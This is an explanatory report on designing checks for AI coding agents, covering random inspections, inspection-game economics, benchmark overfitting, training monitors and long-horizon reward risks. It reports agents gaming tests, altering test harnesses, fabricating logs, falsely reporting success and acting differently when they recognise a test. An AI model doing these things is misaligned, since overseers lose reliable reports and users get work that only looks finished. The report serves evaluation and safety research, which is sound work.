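Repeating the check on known dates only moves the incentive to do fragile work to the last date. Unannounced checks can remove most of that incentive if a check stays possible for as long as the owner needs the work, and if the agent can't recognise a check or cover up faults before it. Economic theory and studies of restaurant inspections support this. No published experiment appears to have tested whether unannounced checks make agents' code last longer.

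### Reasoning back from the last check

Suppose the retailer announces checks at the end of weeks 2, 4, 6 and 8, and gives the agent its 100 points only if the nightly report works at all four checks. Nothing after week 8 can affect the reward, so the agent gains nothing by making the report last into week 9. The earlier checks don't change this, so the agent writes the program to last eight weeks, just as it would if the retailer had planned only the final check.

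The earlier checks don't change the agent's choice, because a report that breaks permanently in week 3 will also fail in week 8. They do help the retailer, who learns about the break a month sooner.

The agent could already build a patch in four hours that lasted exactly four weeks. Suppose it can build one in six hours that lasts eight weeks. Under this timetable, that patch scores 95 − 12 = 83, while the durable fix scores 70.5. Adding a check in week 10 won't help if one more hour of work makes the patch last until then.

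### A check in a random week

Now suppose the retailer makes one check after Friday, in a week it draws by lot from weeks 1 to 8. The agent knows how the draw works but not the result. The four-week patch passes only if the draw falls in the first four weeks, which happens half the time, so it scores

100 × 0.95 × 4/8 − 8 = 39.5

The fix scores 72.0, so the agent now prefers it to the four-week patch. But a patch that lasts all eight weeks still wins.

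| Method | Hours | Known check in week 4 | Random week from 1 to 8 | Random week from 1 to 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable fix | 8 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary patch | 2 | 58.3 | 56.9 | 26.8 |
| Four-week patch | 4 | 87.0 | 39.5 | 6.6 |
| Eight-week patch | 6 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 17.2 |

The last column shows the remedy. The retailer needs the report for 26 weeks, and if the check can fall in any of them, the fix beats all three patches by a wide margin. With n possible weeks, each method scores

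B·p·[(1 − f) + (1 − f)² + … + (1 − f)ⁿ]/n − k·h

Apart from the deduction for the agent's time, this sum is proportional to the retailer's. In both sums, each week the report works counts as much as any other, so the agent has as much reason as the retailer to care whether it works in week 26.

If the retailer doesn't know how long it will need the report, it can make a check equally likely every week, with no end date. With a one-in-eight chance each week, the proper fix scores 70.5 and the eight-week patch 50.4. The agent could build a longer-lasting patch, but if every four extra weeks take two more hours of work, the best one lasts 19 weeks and scores only 64.5. It also takes 11.5 hours, which is longer than the proper fix takes. Random checks don't remove the incentive when a longer-lasting patch takes no extra work. For example, a database key that expires in a year is as easy to create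 as one that expires in a month, and the check will almost certainly come before the year is up.

The retailer could create the same incentives with eight announced weekly checks worth 12.5 points each. For an agent that has handed over its work and can't go back to it, the advantage of a random date is that the retailer needs only one check instead of eight. That hardly matters for an automated test that runs in seconds, which the retailer might as well run every night, but it matters much more if a person has to recount the sales of forty shops.

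### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

In 2023, the economists Ian Ball and Jan Knoepfle worked out when inspections should be predictable. In their model, an employee on a long project secretly works or shirks at each moment. Working can produce a breakthrough, at rate λ_G, and shirking can cause a breakdown, at rate λ_B. Either one ends the project and the employee's income from it. The employer commits to a plan of inspections, each with a fixed cost, and ends the project if an inspection reveals any past shirking.

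Without inspections, shirking for ever would be worth U₀ to the employee and working would be worth less, U₁. To keep the employee working, the next inspection must threaten a loss of at least U₀ − U₁. An inspection at time t threatens a shirking employee with a loss worth

U₀·e^(−(λ_B + r)·t)

today, where r is the discount rate. λ_B appears because the project may break down before the inspector arrives, leaving the employee with nothing to lose. The employer's expected cost shrinks with e^(−(λ_G + r)·t) instead, because an employee who works may reach the breakthrough first and make the inspection unnecessary.

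If the job is mainly to prevent breakdowns, λ_B is larger, and the threat fades faster than the cost as the inspection moves further away. A mixture of early and late dates then deters more shirking than a single date with the same expected cost. But the employer can't just choose between "very soon" and "very late", because an employee who gets past the early date knows it is safe to shirk. The best plan keeps the chance of an inspection constant, at a rate of

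(λ_B + r)·(U₀ − U₁)/U₁

In one of Ball and Knoepfle's examples, regular inspections can be at most 0.49 units of time apart, while random ones can average 0.83 units apart. The random plan costs about 24% less.

Inspections at regular intervals are best instead when the job is mainly to produce breakthroughs. If λ_B and λ_G are equal, the two plans cost the same.

These results assume that an inspection always exposes past shirking. If inspections sometimes miss it, a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new, so the employer should space inspections out. Inspecting at regular intervals is then best even for some maintenance jobs. When breakdowns are frequent enough, the best plan is to hold no inspections for a period after each one, possibly inspect when that period ends, and keep the chance of an inspection constant from then on.

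### Information or effort

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, start from what the inspector wants. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but the firm's effort makes high quality more likely. The public can't observe quality, so the firm's earnings depend on its reputation. An inspection reveals the firm's quality and corrects its reputation.

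Effort today therefore pays off at the next inspection, and only if the improvement lasts until then. The firm makes a full effort as long as, at every moment,

average of e^(−(r + λ)·T) ≥ q

Here T is the time until the next inspection, r is the firm's discount rate, λ is how quickly quality changes, and q rises with the cost of effort.

Suppose r + λ is 0.1 a week and q is 0.5. If the inspector announces the dates, the firm has the least incentive just after an inspection, when the next is furthest away, so the gap can't exceed 6.9 weeks. As the date approaches, the firm has more incentive than necessary. A constant chance of inspection avoids this excess, so the average gap can rise to 10 weeks.

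An inspector who mainly wants information should use fixed dates, because a random check might come the day after the previous one, when there is little to learn. If the inspector also wants to motivate effort, the best plan is either fixed dates or a period without inspections followed by a constant chance of one. Varas and colleagues also show that, when information has value, fixed dates tend to be better if inspections are cheap, while random dates tend to be better if effort is burdensome.

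Randomness helps for different reasons in the two models. In Varas and colleagues' model, a firm's incentive at any moment depends only on when the next inspection will come, not on whether the firm has already shirked. Ball and Knoepfle argue that random dates have an advantage because of this assumption. They find that when an inspection exposes past shirking, randomness helps only if shirking also makes breakdowns happen sooner.

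Under both models, random checks suit the nightly report better, because the work consists of keeping something running. But if the retailer wants to know whether the figures are right when it orders its Christmas stock, it should check them before ordering. Neither paper discusses AI, so these applications are inferences. In both models, somebody chooses how hard to work from one moment to the next, so the models fit an agent that maintains a system for months better than one that hands over a program and leaves.

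Both models also assume that the inspector sticks to the plan. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the older theory of inspection games to AI and describes what can happen when the inspector doesn't. Suppose the agent gains 17 points from a patch but loses 100 if caught, and a check always detects a patch. The agent gains nothing by patching if the retailer checks at least 17% of repairs. But if the retailer loses 7 points by checking and gains 139 by catching a patch, checking is worthwhile only when at least 5% of repairs are patches. If both sides choose freely, the retailer ends up checking 17% of repairs, and 5% of repairs are patches. Doubling the penalty halves the rate of checks to 8.5%, but 5% of repairs are still patches.

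A retailer that committed to checking 18% of repairs could deter every patch. The checks would then find nothing, and someone would suggest cutting them to save money. An automatic lottery that is hard to cancel makes the commitment easier to keep. Varas and colleagues suggest that an inspector who oversees many firms could commit to inspecting a set share of them each period.

### Surprise in restaurant kitchens

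Many hotels, food courts and grocery stores in Los Angeles County contain several food businesses. Health inspectors arrive unannounced but often inspect more than one business in a building on the same day, so those inspected later may know that an inspector is coming. Makofske (2018) used this in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* to measure the effect of surprise, with data from 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses. The study compares each business's results on days when it was the only one inspected in the building with its results on days when several were inspected, so permanent differences in cleanliness between businesses do not affect the comparison.

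When a business received the only inspection of the day, the inspector found 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more of the most severe kind. The overall increase is small in absolute terms, about 0.28 violations on top of an average of 3.59. Makofske considers the estimates a lower bound because the first business inspected on a day with several inspections was also surprised, and the records didn't show which one that was.

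Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, used Las Vegas restaurant inspection records that include starting times. Inspectors recorded 31% more critical violations when a restaurant came first in a visit than when the same restaurant came later and had an average of 84 minutes' notice. Being first raised the number of faults that a quick reminder to staff could correct, such as failing to wash hands, by 25.6%, but raised the number that nobody could fix that day, such as bad plumbing or pests, by only 4.9%. The main results held after Makofske accounted for inspector fatigue and for the possibility that inspectors went first to restaurants with poor records.

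Makofske measured what inspectors found, not how clean the kitchens were between visits. The studies show that advance notice improves inspection results, but not that making every inspection a surprise would make kitchens cleaner, although Makofske expects it would. Varas and colleagues cite a field experiment in which companies subject to random safety inspections had 9.4% fewer injuries than companies without inspections. The experiment supports random inspections over none, but it doesn't compare surprise visits with announced ones.

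A coding agent that recognises a test can change its behaviour for it. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated much less on one task when its instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits so that agents don't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. But keeping the date of a check secret achieves little if the check looks unusual, or if it always uses the same sample files and the agent can special-case them.

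### When the agent sees the results

Learning how the retailer draws the date does not weaken the incentive, because the scores above already assume that the agent knows the odds. But if the retailer reuses the same test and the agent sees its result each time, the agent can gradually learn what the test contains and fit its work to it.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents long runs and many chances to submit, reports two cases in which an agent's score greatly overstated its usual performance. In one task, agents had to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. The judge at first reused a single course, and one agent's robot scored 301.5 on it but averaged about 12 over 100 trials. In a dungeon game, another agent deliberately made its program's results more variable, which raised the chance that one submission would score very well. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501,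 while its average was 484. The developers responded by hiding the random settings, limiting submissions, adding waiting periods and giving less detailed feedback.

If an agent keeps receiving scores from hidden tests, it can raise its score without improving its work. Suppose a hidden test has 100 cases, and an agent submits twenty versions of a program that would each pass 80% of such cases in the long run. Chance alone will lift the best score to about 87%, so the agent can choose a higher-scoring version that is no better than the others. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) cites earlier research on this problem and recommends repeated trials and error bars.

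Agents that write their own checks can have the same problem. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), AI models built other AI agents and improved them against tests the models had written themselves. Across 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the average gain was 16.9 points on the model's own tests but only 3.2 points on the benchmark's held-out tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues also found that longer search against visible tests widened the gap in several settings.

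*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that what a system learns about a scorer can also build up in its prompts or shared memory, without further training. If the retailer's agent keeps notes from one job to the next, a successful trick can spread to later repairs.

Withholding feedback hinders honest work as well as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) compared agents that had one attempt at a software problem with agents that could try again after learning that they had failed. On ordinary problems, further attempts raised the pass rate from 80% to 83%. On problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that agents could pass only by cheating, further attempts raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Letting the agent stop and flag the problem for a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

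In training, some results have to affect the reward, because a check that never does creates no incentive. A developer can base the reward on new held-out tests each time, and keep other tests out of training altogether to measure whether a rising reward still means better work.

### An agent that can come back

Some agents stay on to maintain what they build, so they can mend or hide faults between checks. Suppose the retailer announces a check for week 8, and the agent needs one hour to mend the ordinary patch whenever it breaks. The agent can ignore a break until just before the check. The patch then scores about 90 on average, compared with 70.5 for the fix, but the retailer has no working report for an average of 2.3 of the first seven weeks.

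If there is a one-in-eight chance of a check each week, the agent loses 12.5 points on average by leaving the report broken for a week and 2 points by mending it, so it does best to mend it immediately. It may still choose the patch over the fix, but the retailer's report rarely stays broken for long.

Ball and Knoepfle reach a similar conclusion in an extension of their model, where evidence of shirking can disappear once the employee returns to work. If the evidence disappears quickly, the employee can "cram" before a known inspection date, so random inspections become the best plan.

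Checking on random dates helps much less when hiding a fault is as quick as fixing it. The agent could fill in a shop's missing figures with last week's sales, or write a log entry for a run that never happened. In the number-guessing game, DeepSeek v4 Pro often invented log entries when it expected a grader to read the log. A surprise check that relies on such records will find the same false figures as an announced one. The retailer needs evidence that the agent can't alter, such as the tills' totals and copies of each night's report on a separate system.

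Such records also make surprise less important. If the retailer keeps every night's report out of the agent's reach, it can announce the date of each review, because the review will cover every night since the previous one. But no review covers the nights after the final one.

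## Can a check at the deadline predict what will fail afterwards?

A better check at the deadline can find a fault without waiting for it to cause a failure, if the fault is already in the work or a tester can imitate the later change that will expose it. It can't do this for changes nobody foresees, although reviewers and follow-up tasks give some warning. No published study appears to have measured how well a deadline check predicts which of an agent's programs will break months later.

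| Check on Friday | Coverage gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests that combine features | Closes much of it | No effect |
| Altered dates, loads and dependencies | Finds faults that appear only in unusual conditions | Closes it for changes the tester can imitate |
| Rerunning all earlier tests | Finds regressions | No effect |
| Review by a maintainer or a model | Finds some faults | Can predict some failures from the code |
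| A follow-up task for a second agent | Finds faults that get in the way of the new task | Gives warning of similar future changes |

### How good the prediction has to be

In the worked example, the agent prefers the patch to the durable fix by 91 points to 74. Suppose the retailer adds a check that rejects a share c of the patches that would otherwise have passed, and wrongly rejects a share e of the sound fixes. The agent then prefers the fix if

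95c − 90e > 17

To stop a patch from coming out ahead of a sound fix, a check that never rejects sound fixes needs to catch only about one patch in five. A check that wrongly rejects a fifth of sound fixes needs to catch 37% of patches. Rejecting more repairs doesn't help by itself, because a check that rejected half of all patches and fixes at random would still leave the patch ahead.

### Changing the date, the load and the library

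Held-out tests that combine features, like those in SpecBench, run under the conditions at the deadline. An ageing test instead runs the same program with the clock set forward. Wiedemann, a developer for the Linux distribution openSUSE, routinely builds software with the date set 15 years ahead, because some users will keep it that long. This exposed a project whose tests would have failed after 2023, when a security certificate expired (Wiedemann, 2019, *Extend test cert validity to 2049*).

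A larger trial involved programs that store the time as a 32-bit count of seconds, which runs out on 19 January 2038. According to openSUSE's *Open-Source Community Tackling Y2K38 Epoch* (2026), developers set a build system's clock to a date in 2038, and many packages failed to compile or pass their tests.

Some of these failures come from the tests rather than the program. The certificate in Wiedemann's case belonged to the project's tests, and openSUSE's *trackerbug* describes the same problem in other packages, whose tests assume that a cookie or certificate is still valid. Counting these failures against the agent would reject sound work and so raise e.

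The database checks whether the nightly report's temporary key has expired, so moving the clock on the report's own machine doesn't reveal the failure. The tester needs a copy of the database with its clock set to 2 March. Running the report against that copy reveals the failure on Friday, which turns the time gap into a coverage gap that a test can close.

Stress tests deliberately change the load or break parts of the system. FoundationDB's developers test their distributed database by simulating a whole group of machines inside one process, and they can repeat any run exactly. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* reports that the simulation usually runs about ten times faster than real time, so simulating 26 weeks would take about 18 days. Testers can save more time by making failures more frequent than in ordinary use. The developers estimate that they have run the equivalent of a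 trillion hours of processor time, partly because their simulated failures are so intense.

Testers can treat dependencies the same way if the new version already exists. If the till supplier has released a preview of its next library, the retailer can run the report with it on Friday.

### Rerunning the old tests

Rerunning every earlier test, as Pan and colleagues recommend, is probably the easiest improvement, since most of the harm in SWE-Maintain came from code that already failed one of those tests.

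Old tests can also become wrong when the specification changes. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives agents chains of 5 to 15 requests, each starting from the code the agent wrote for the previous ones. Most of the hidden checks retest earlier behaviour, with expected results updated wherever the new version requires it. In one chain, for example, the agent upgrades an interpreter for the programming language Lua, and Lua 5.3 changes the results of some calculations. Rerunning the old tests unchanged would penalise an agent for following the new specification.

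These checks are hard to pass. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, completed every step of a chain in 18.5% of its attempts, and on 38 of the 69 chains, no model succeeded in any attempt. Zeng and colleagues found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

### Checking the task and the agent's methods

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models, is the fullest account of how a developer tries to improve these checks. It sets three requirements for a check. The check should use few enough resources to run throughout training, which human experts usually don't. It should reflect what the user wants, which tests usually don't. And it should stay reliable when a model learns to exploit it, which model reviewers usually don't.

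The team first checked the tasks, using an agent that opens each project, reads the request and the tests, and judges whether the request is clear and whether the tests match it. One request consisted of just the words "do-while loop", but its tests also covered an unrelated feature. Another task's tests required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. When the agent was also given worked examples and a reference solution, its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 91 out of 100 for clarity and 81 for the match between request and tests.

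Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a low pass rate doesn't always mean the task is hard. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

The team then reviewed how agents had reached their answers. Some had looked for an existing solution, some had altered the tests or the system that ran them, and some had fitted their code to the visible tests.

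| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of those attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Altering the system that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Attempts that fitted code to the visible tests therefore succeeded less often. The difference is larger than the table suggests, because the overall rate includes these attempts. Without them, it would be about 64%, 12 points higher than for the attempts that overfitted. This doesn't prove that overfitting caused the failures, since agents may resort to it when they are already stuck, but it suggests that overfitting did little to help agents pass these final tests.

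Retrieving a solution did earn reward, so the team added a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt during training and penalises suspicious steps. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent examines new attempts, and the team adds any recurring trick to the list the monitor checks for. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
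|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Anyone who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

The 20-point rise in clean solutions is encouraging, but the same monitor was used both in training and to classify solutions as clean. A solution that used a new trick the monitor missed would be counted as clean in the first row. Some of the rise may also come from problems the model had solved with a shortcut but could already solve without one.

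A clean method also doesn't make the result durable. A solution copied from the project's own developers may last longer than one the agent worked out itself. The monitor is more relevant to later failure if it looks for likely causes of that failure. For instance, the record of the agent's commands would include its request for a database key that expires on 1 March, even if the date appeared nowhere in the finished program.

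### Can a reviewer see trouble coming?

Reviewers can spot duplicated logic or a temporary key, but they also reject good work. In METR's study, maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. If reviewers rejected sound fixes to the nightly report that often, they would have to catch 48% of the patches for the agent to prefer the fix.

Model reviewers are cheaper but have their own weaknesses. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team had models judge whole programs that agents had written from a description, and compared the verdicts with existing test results. The reviewing models often read the code without running it, or tested single functions without starting the whole program. Some fixed the faults before grading, and some explained away failed tests.

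Better instructions helped the reviewer up to a point. Choosing among up to four programs, it picked the one with the best test results 57.9% of the time with the first revised instructions and 67.4% of the time three revisions later. Adding another set of detailed rules lowered the rate to 59.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 70.4%.

The reviewer's choices also helped modestly in training. A model trained on 9,139 examples the reviewer approved scored 23.5 on a later benchmark, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of examples chosen at random. A model trained on all 19,050 examples, with no reviewer, scored 24.8.

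The team found that when a reviewer saw only a web page's code and screenshots, models learned to win its approval by writing longer and longer code. A reviewer that judged the page by clicking through it in a browser avoided this problem and gave better training results.

These comparisons all measure agreement with tests or with people's opinions at the time. They show that models can find existing faults, which is useful for closing a coverage gap, but they don't show whether a model can tell a patch that will last a month from a fix that will last for years.

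### A second agent as the check

The grader can have a second agent change the code instead of asking a reviewer whether it will be easy to change. The retailer could ask the second agent to add a forty-first shop to the report, and base part of the first agent's reward on whether the second agent succeeds.

Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, give this idea a mathematical form. They define the burden that a program leaves behind as the expected cost of all later changes, with distant changes counting for less:

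M(C₀) = E[ M(C₀→C₁) + γ·M(C₁→C₂) + γ²·M(C₂→C₃) + … ]

C₀ is the original program, C₁ is the program after one change, and so on. Nobody can test every possible sequence of changes, so the paper tries several different first changes and averages the effort they take. The changes add a feature, alter the program's inputs or outputs, reorganise its data, or require better error handling. The paper found that measures based on reading the code, such as complexity, often contradicted one another, while measures based on making a change agreed.

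Stopping after one change saves a lot of computing, but it misses damage that builds up slowly, as the untidiness in SlopCodeBench did.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* comes closest to testing a follow-up task as a check. The researchers removed the contents of some functions from real projects, had agents write them again, and kept only the versions that passed all the existing tests. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents then did worse on the next task, by up to 13.1 points, when they built on this code instead of the human original.

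Code that passes today's tests can still hinder the next task. Differences in input checks and error handling are the clearest predictors of failures on the next task, but a model reviewer linked the failed test to such a difference in only about a fifth of the cases it examined.

This seems to conflict with SWE-Maintain, where the disadvantage disappeared once the code passed every earlier test. The size of the work may explain the difference, since the follow-up tasks here changed three files on average, while a typical change in SWE-Maintain touched one. The models were also older, and the researchers ran each combination only once per task.

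A follow-up task gives a noisy signal. Suppose the second agent fails on 20% of the sound fixes. It must then fail on at least 37% of the patches, by the earlier formula, before the first agent prefers the fix. This 17-point gap is larger than any in the experiment, but the experiment averaged over good and bad agent code, so a real patch might produce a larger gap.

The retailer can make this check more predictive by choosing follow-up tasks that are likely to break a patch, such as a change in the till files. It should draw them from a varied set and keep the choice secret, or the first agent may prepare only for the task it expects. It should also measure how much work the second agent needed, because a very capable agent can succeed even with poor code.

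### A reward for keeping later tasks possible

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) builds a similar idea into the agent's reward. The agent gets reward for leaving the world in a state where it could still do other tasks, such as putting flowers in a vase. This is meant to stop it from doing needless damage, such as breaking the vase on its way across a room, without anyone having to list every kind of damage in advance.

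When the current task ends, the agent receives an extra

β·Σ F(i)·γ^N(i)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and N(i) is the number of steps it would take from the present state. γ is again a discount factor, so a task that takes longer adds less, and an impossible task adds nothing. β sets the importance of future tasks, and the researchers chose the highest value that still let the agent finish its current task.

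This reward can make an agent interfere with other people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a belt towards a customer who will eat it. An agent that wants to keep every future task possible takes the dish away, because some of those tasks involve the sushi. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's results with a baseline in which the agent does nothing. In a world without chance events, N(i) then becomes the number of steps needed from the agent's state or from the baseline state, whichever is larger. The agent gains nothing by saving the sushi, because the customer eats it in the baseline.

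They tested this in gridworlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per attempt. The unwanted act is interfering with the dish in the sushi game, and breaking the vase or pushing a box into a place it can't leave in the others.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
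| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start failed in the box games because the task itself made a return impossible. Once the agent had lost that reward, it had no reason to avoid further damage. The exact version of the future-task reward ran out of memory with three boxes. The estimated version could handle three boxes but prevented only about two-thirds of the damage.

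The baseline for the comparison also has to start at the right moment. In one example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. If the baseline restarts after every step, it includes the broken vase once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close it. The researchers therefore start the baseline at the beginning of the task. The same applies to the temporary key, because once the agent has installed it, it will expire by default.

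To apply this method to software, a developer would need a realistic list of future tasks. In the gridworlds, every possible state of the board was equally likely to be a future goal, but most possible states of a program are useless. Past requests from similar projects would be a better source. The developer would also need to estimate how long each task would take, perhaps by having a second agent try a few.

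The baseline needs to change as well. Suppose that adding a shop takes two steps after the durable fix, six after the patch, and ten if the agent does nothing about the crash. With γ at 0.9 and no baseline, the agent would earn 0.81 for the fix and 0.53 for the patch. With the do-nothing baseline, it would earn 0.35 for either, because the rule penalises making later work harder than it would be if the agent did nothing, but doesn't reward making it easier. For repairs, the developer would need to use a sound repair as the baseline instead. If that repair also left a two-step task, the scores would again be 0.81 and 0.53.

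*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) gives a small example of the same tradeoff in robotics. A simulated robot moved blocks without knowing its next task. When its planner considered only the current task, the robot put a block where the next task needed a clear space and had to move it again. When the planner also considered the expected effort of future tasks, the robot did slightly more work at first and avoided the second move.

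### Training on what happens later

No published method appears to train coding agents on how easily others can extend their code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, still recommends running the tests as the main reward for fixing reported problems. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) adds a reward from a linter, a program that scans code for common mistakes and security weaknesses. This can discourage some bad habits, but it doesn't test what happens when someone changes the code or track what happens to the code later.

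Models can also easily exploit rewards based on how code looks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) mentions models that learn to split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. The erosion measure in SlopCodeBench would probably reward the same trick, since it counts only the complexity of large functions.

Jackson and colleagues' own method comes closer to using later results. They train Composer, the coding model in the Cursor editor, on how users respond to its work, and can release a new version every five hours. In one comparison, the new version's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. An edit that stays has passed a small delayed check. But users currently respond within about an hour, so they can notice a broken page but not a key that expires in March. Jackson and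 colleagues expect slower and more informative feedback as agents take on longer tasks.

### Making the builder maintain the work

The retailer could avoid predicting failures by making the agent responsible for them. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, studied this arrangement by asking when a government should hire one company to both build and run a public building, such as a prison.

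In Hart's model, the builder can put money into two things that the contract doesn't specify. The first, i, improves the building, which raises the benefit to society by g(i) and lowers the running cost by s(i). The second, e, lowers the running cost by c(e) but harms the service by b(e), enough that society would prefer the builder to spend nothing on it. Hart's example is an electric fence, which saves on guards but may not be what the government intended.

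| | Useful spending, i | Harmful saving, e |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | Continue until g′(i) + s′(i) = 1 | None |
| Separate contracts | None | None |
| One contract for both | Continue until s′(i) = 1 | Continue until c′(e) = 1 |

A builder who won't run the prison spends nothing on useful improvements or harmful savings, because somebody else will pay the running costs. A builder who also runs the prison makes harmful savings and spends more on useful improvements, though still too little, because the builder ignores the benefit to society. Hart concludes that a single contract for building and running is better when the government can specify the quality of the service but not of the building, and that separate contracts are better in the opposite case. Hart tentatively suggests that a single contract may suit hospitals, while separate contracts may suit prisons and schools.

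The nightly report example shows both effects. Suppose the agent has to repair the report whenever it breaks over 26 weeks, and loses the usual 2 points for each hour of work. The patch breaks 2.6 times on average in that period, and the durable fix 0.13 times. If each repair takes an hour, the agent still prefers the patch, which may suit the retailer too if the repairs are quick. If each repair takes more than about three and a half hours, the agent prefers the durable fix.

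But the agent can also avoid repairs by making the program skip every file it can't read. Joint responsibility therefore discourages fragile completion but can encourage cosmetic completion. *'Build It or Not'*, another economic model of public projects, recommends one contract when a better design lowers running costs and separate contracts when it raises them. Good error reporting raises running costs, because each warning gives the maintainer something to do.

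The retailer can limit this problem by requiring the report to match the tills' own totals every morning. Skipping a shop then no longer saves the agent any trouble.

### Does every fixed check wear out?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their checks. It gives three reasons. People can't specify everything they want until they see a result that lacks some of it. Training pushes a model towards whatever the check rewards, including results it passes by mistake. And by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

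The team's training results support the second reason. Without the monitor, the model's pass rate stayed high late in training, but its rate of clean solutions fell sharply. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes many new forms of reward hacking in the later stages of training. Jackson and colleagues also had to correct their reward after Composer found ways around it.

The best reply is that a standard can stay fixed while the test cases change. Zeng and colleagues base their checks on published specifications, official test collections and the behaviour of existing programs. A more capable agent can't change what the Lua specification requires, and the grader can compare its program with a trusted one on new inputs each time. Rice's theorem is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because a grader doesn't have to judge every possible program. It can instead require the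 agent to supply a proof that its program meets the specification. Checking such a proof is mechanical, and a cleverer agent doesn't make it harder.

Zeng and colleagues had to repair their graders before releasing them, though the specification stayed the same. When they attacked early versions of the graders, several forms of cheating earned full marks. In one case, stored answers made a function look 194 times faster, while the reference solution was only 38 times faster.

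The claim is therefore too strong for tasks with a complete, independent specification, but more convincing for requests like the retailer's, where the user leaves much of what they want unstated. It is also hard to test, because any fixed check that fails can be dismissed as a bad check.

A grader can also test durability on Friday by using an old specification whose successor already exists. For example, it can have an agent implement Lua 5.3 and immediately check how well the program handles the upgrade to Lua 5.4. But the agent may have read about Lua 5.4 during training and prepared for it, in which case success is weaker evidence that the program will handle a change the agent didn't know about, such as the till supplier's next redesign.

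## Does grading an agent over a longer period create new risks?

Yes, because an agent whose reward depends on week 4 has just as much reason to interfere with whatever decides the week-4 result as to make its work last until then. Models have already learned to avoid being graded, influence later judges and falsify logs, though in short tasks rather than over weeks. The danger depends largely on what the agent can still do after it hands over its work. An alternative is to reward the agent on Friday according to how long an overseer expects the work to last, but this helps only with faults the overseer can foresee.

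### One stake, two effects

Friday's check gives the retailer's agent no reason to make its work last into March, but also no reason to keep an account on the retailer's system or to care who reviews the report then. Rewarding the agent for March's results gives it a reason for all three. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind argue in a blog post that rewarding distant outcomes strengthens the incentive to pursue subgoals that help with almost any aim, such as gaining access or money.

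Cohen and colleagues describe an agent in a sealed room that is indifferent to the outside world. Even that agent would stop being indifferent if the operator waited four weeks and graded it on what had happened outside.

Short-sighted agents carry risks too, though. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses models that aim to do well in training and evaluations. Many of them wouldn't care about events years away, so they would have little reason to sabotage future systems. But they would also do what the post calls "Potemkin work", which is good only where somebody might check it. According to the post, this is most worrying in AI safety research, where errors are hard to spot and poor work could leave developers falsely confident. One possible remedy it lists is to base rewards on long-term measurements, so grading an agent over a longer period might reduce this risk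 while adding another.

### Two meanings of "episode"

To tell whether a later check changes the agent's incentives, it helps to separate the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode, which people often confuse. Carlsmith draws this distinction in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of *Scheming AIs*. The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the graded period. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the graded period may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because nothing that happens after 1 July can affect the model.

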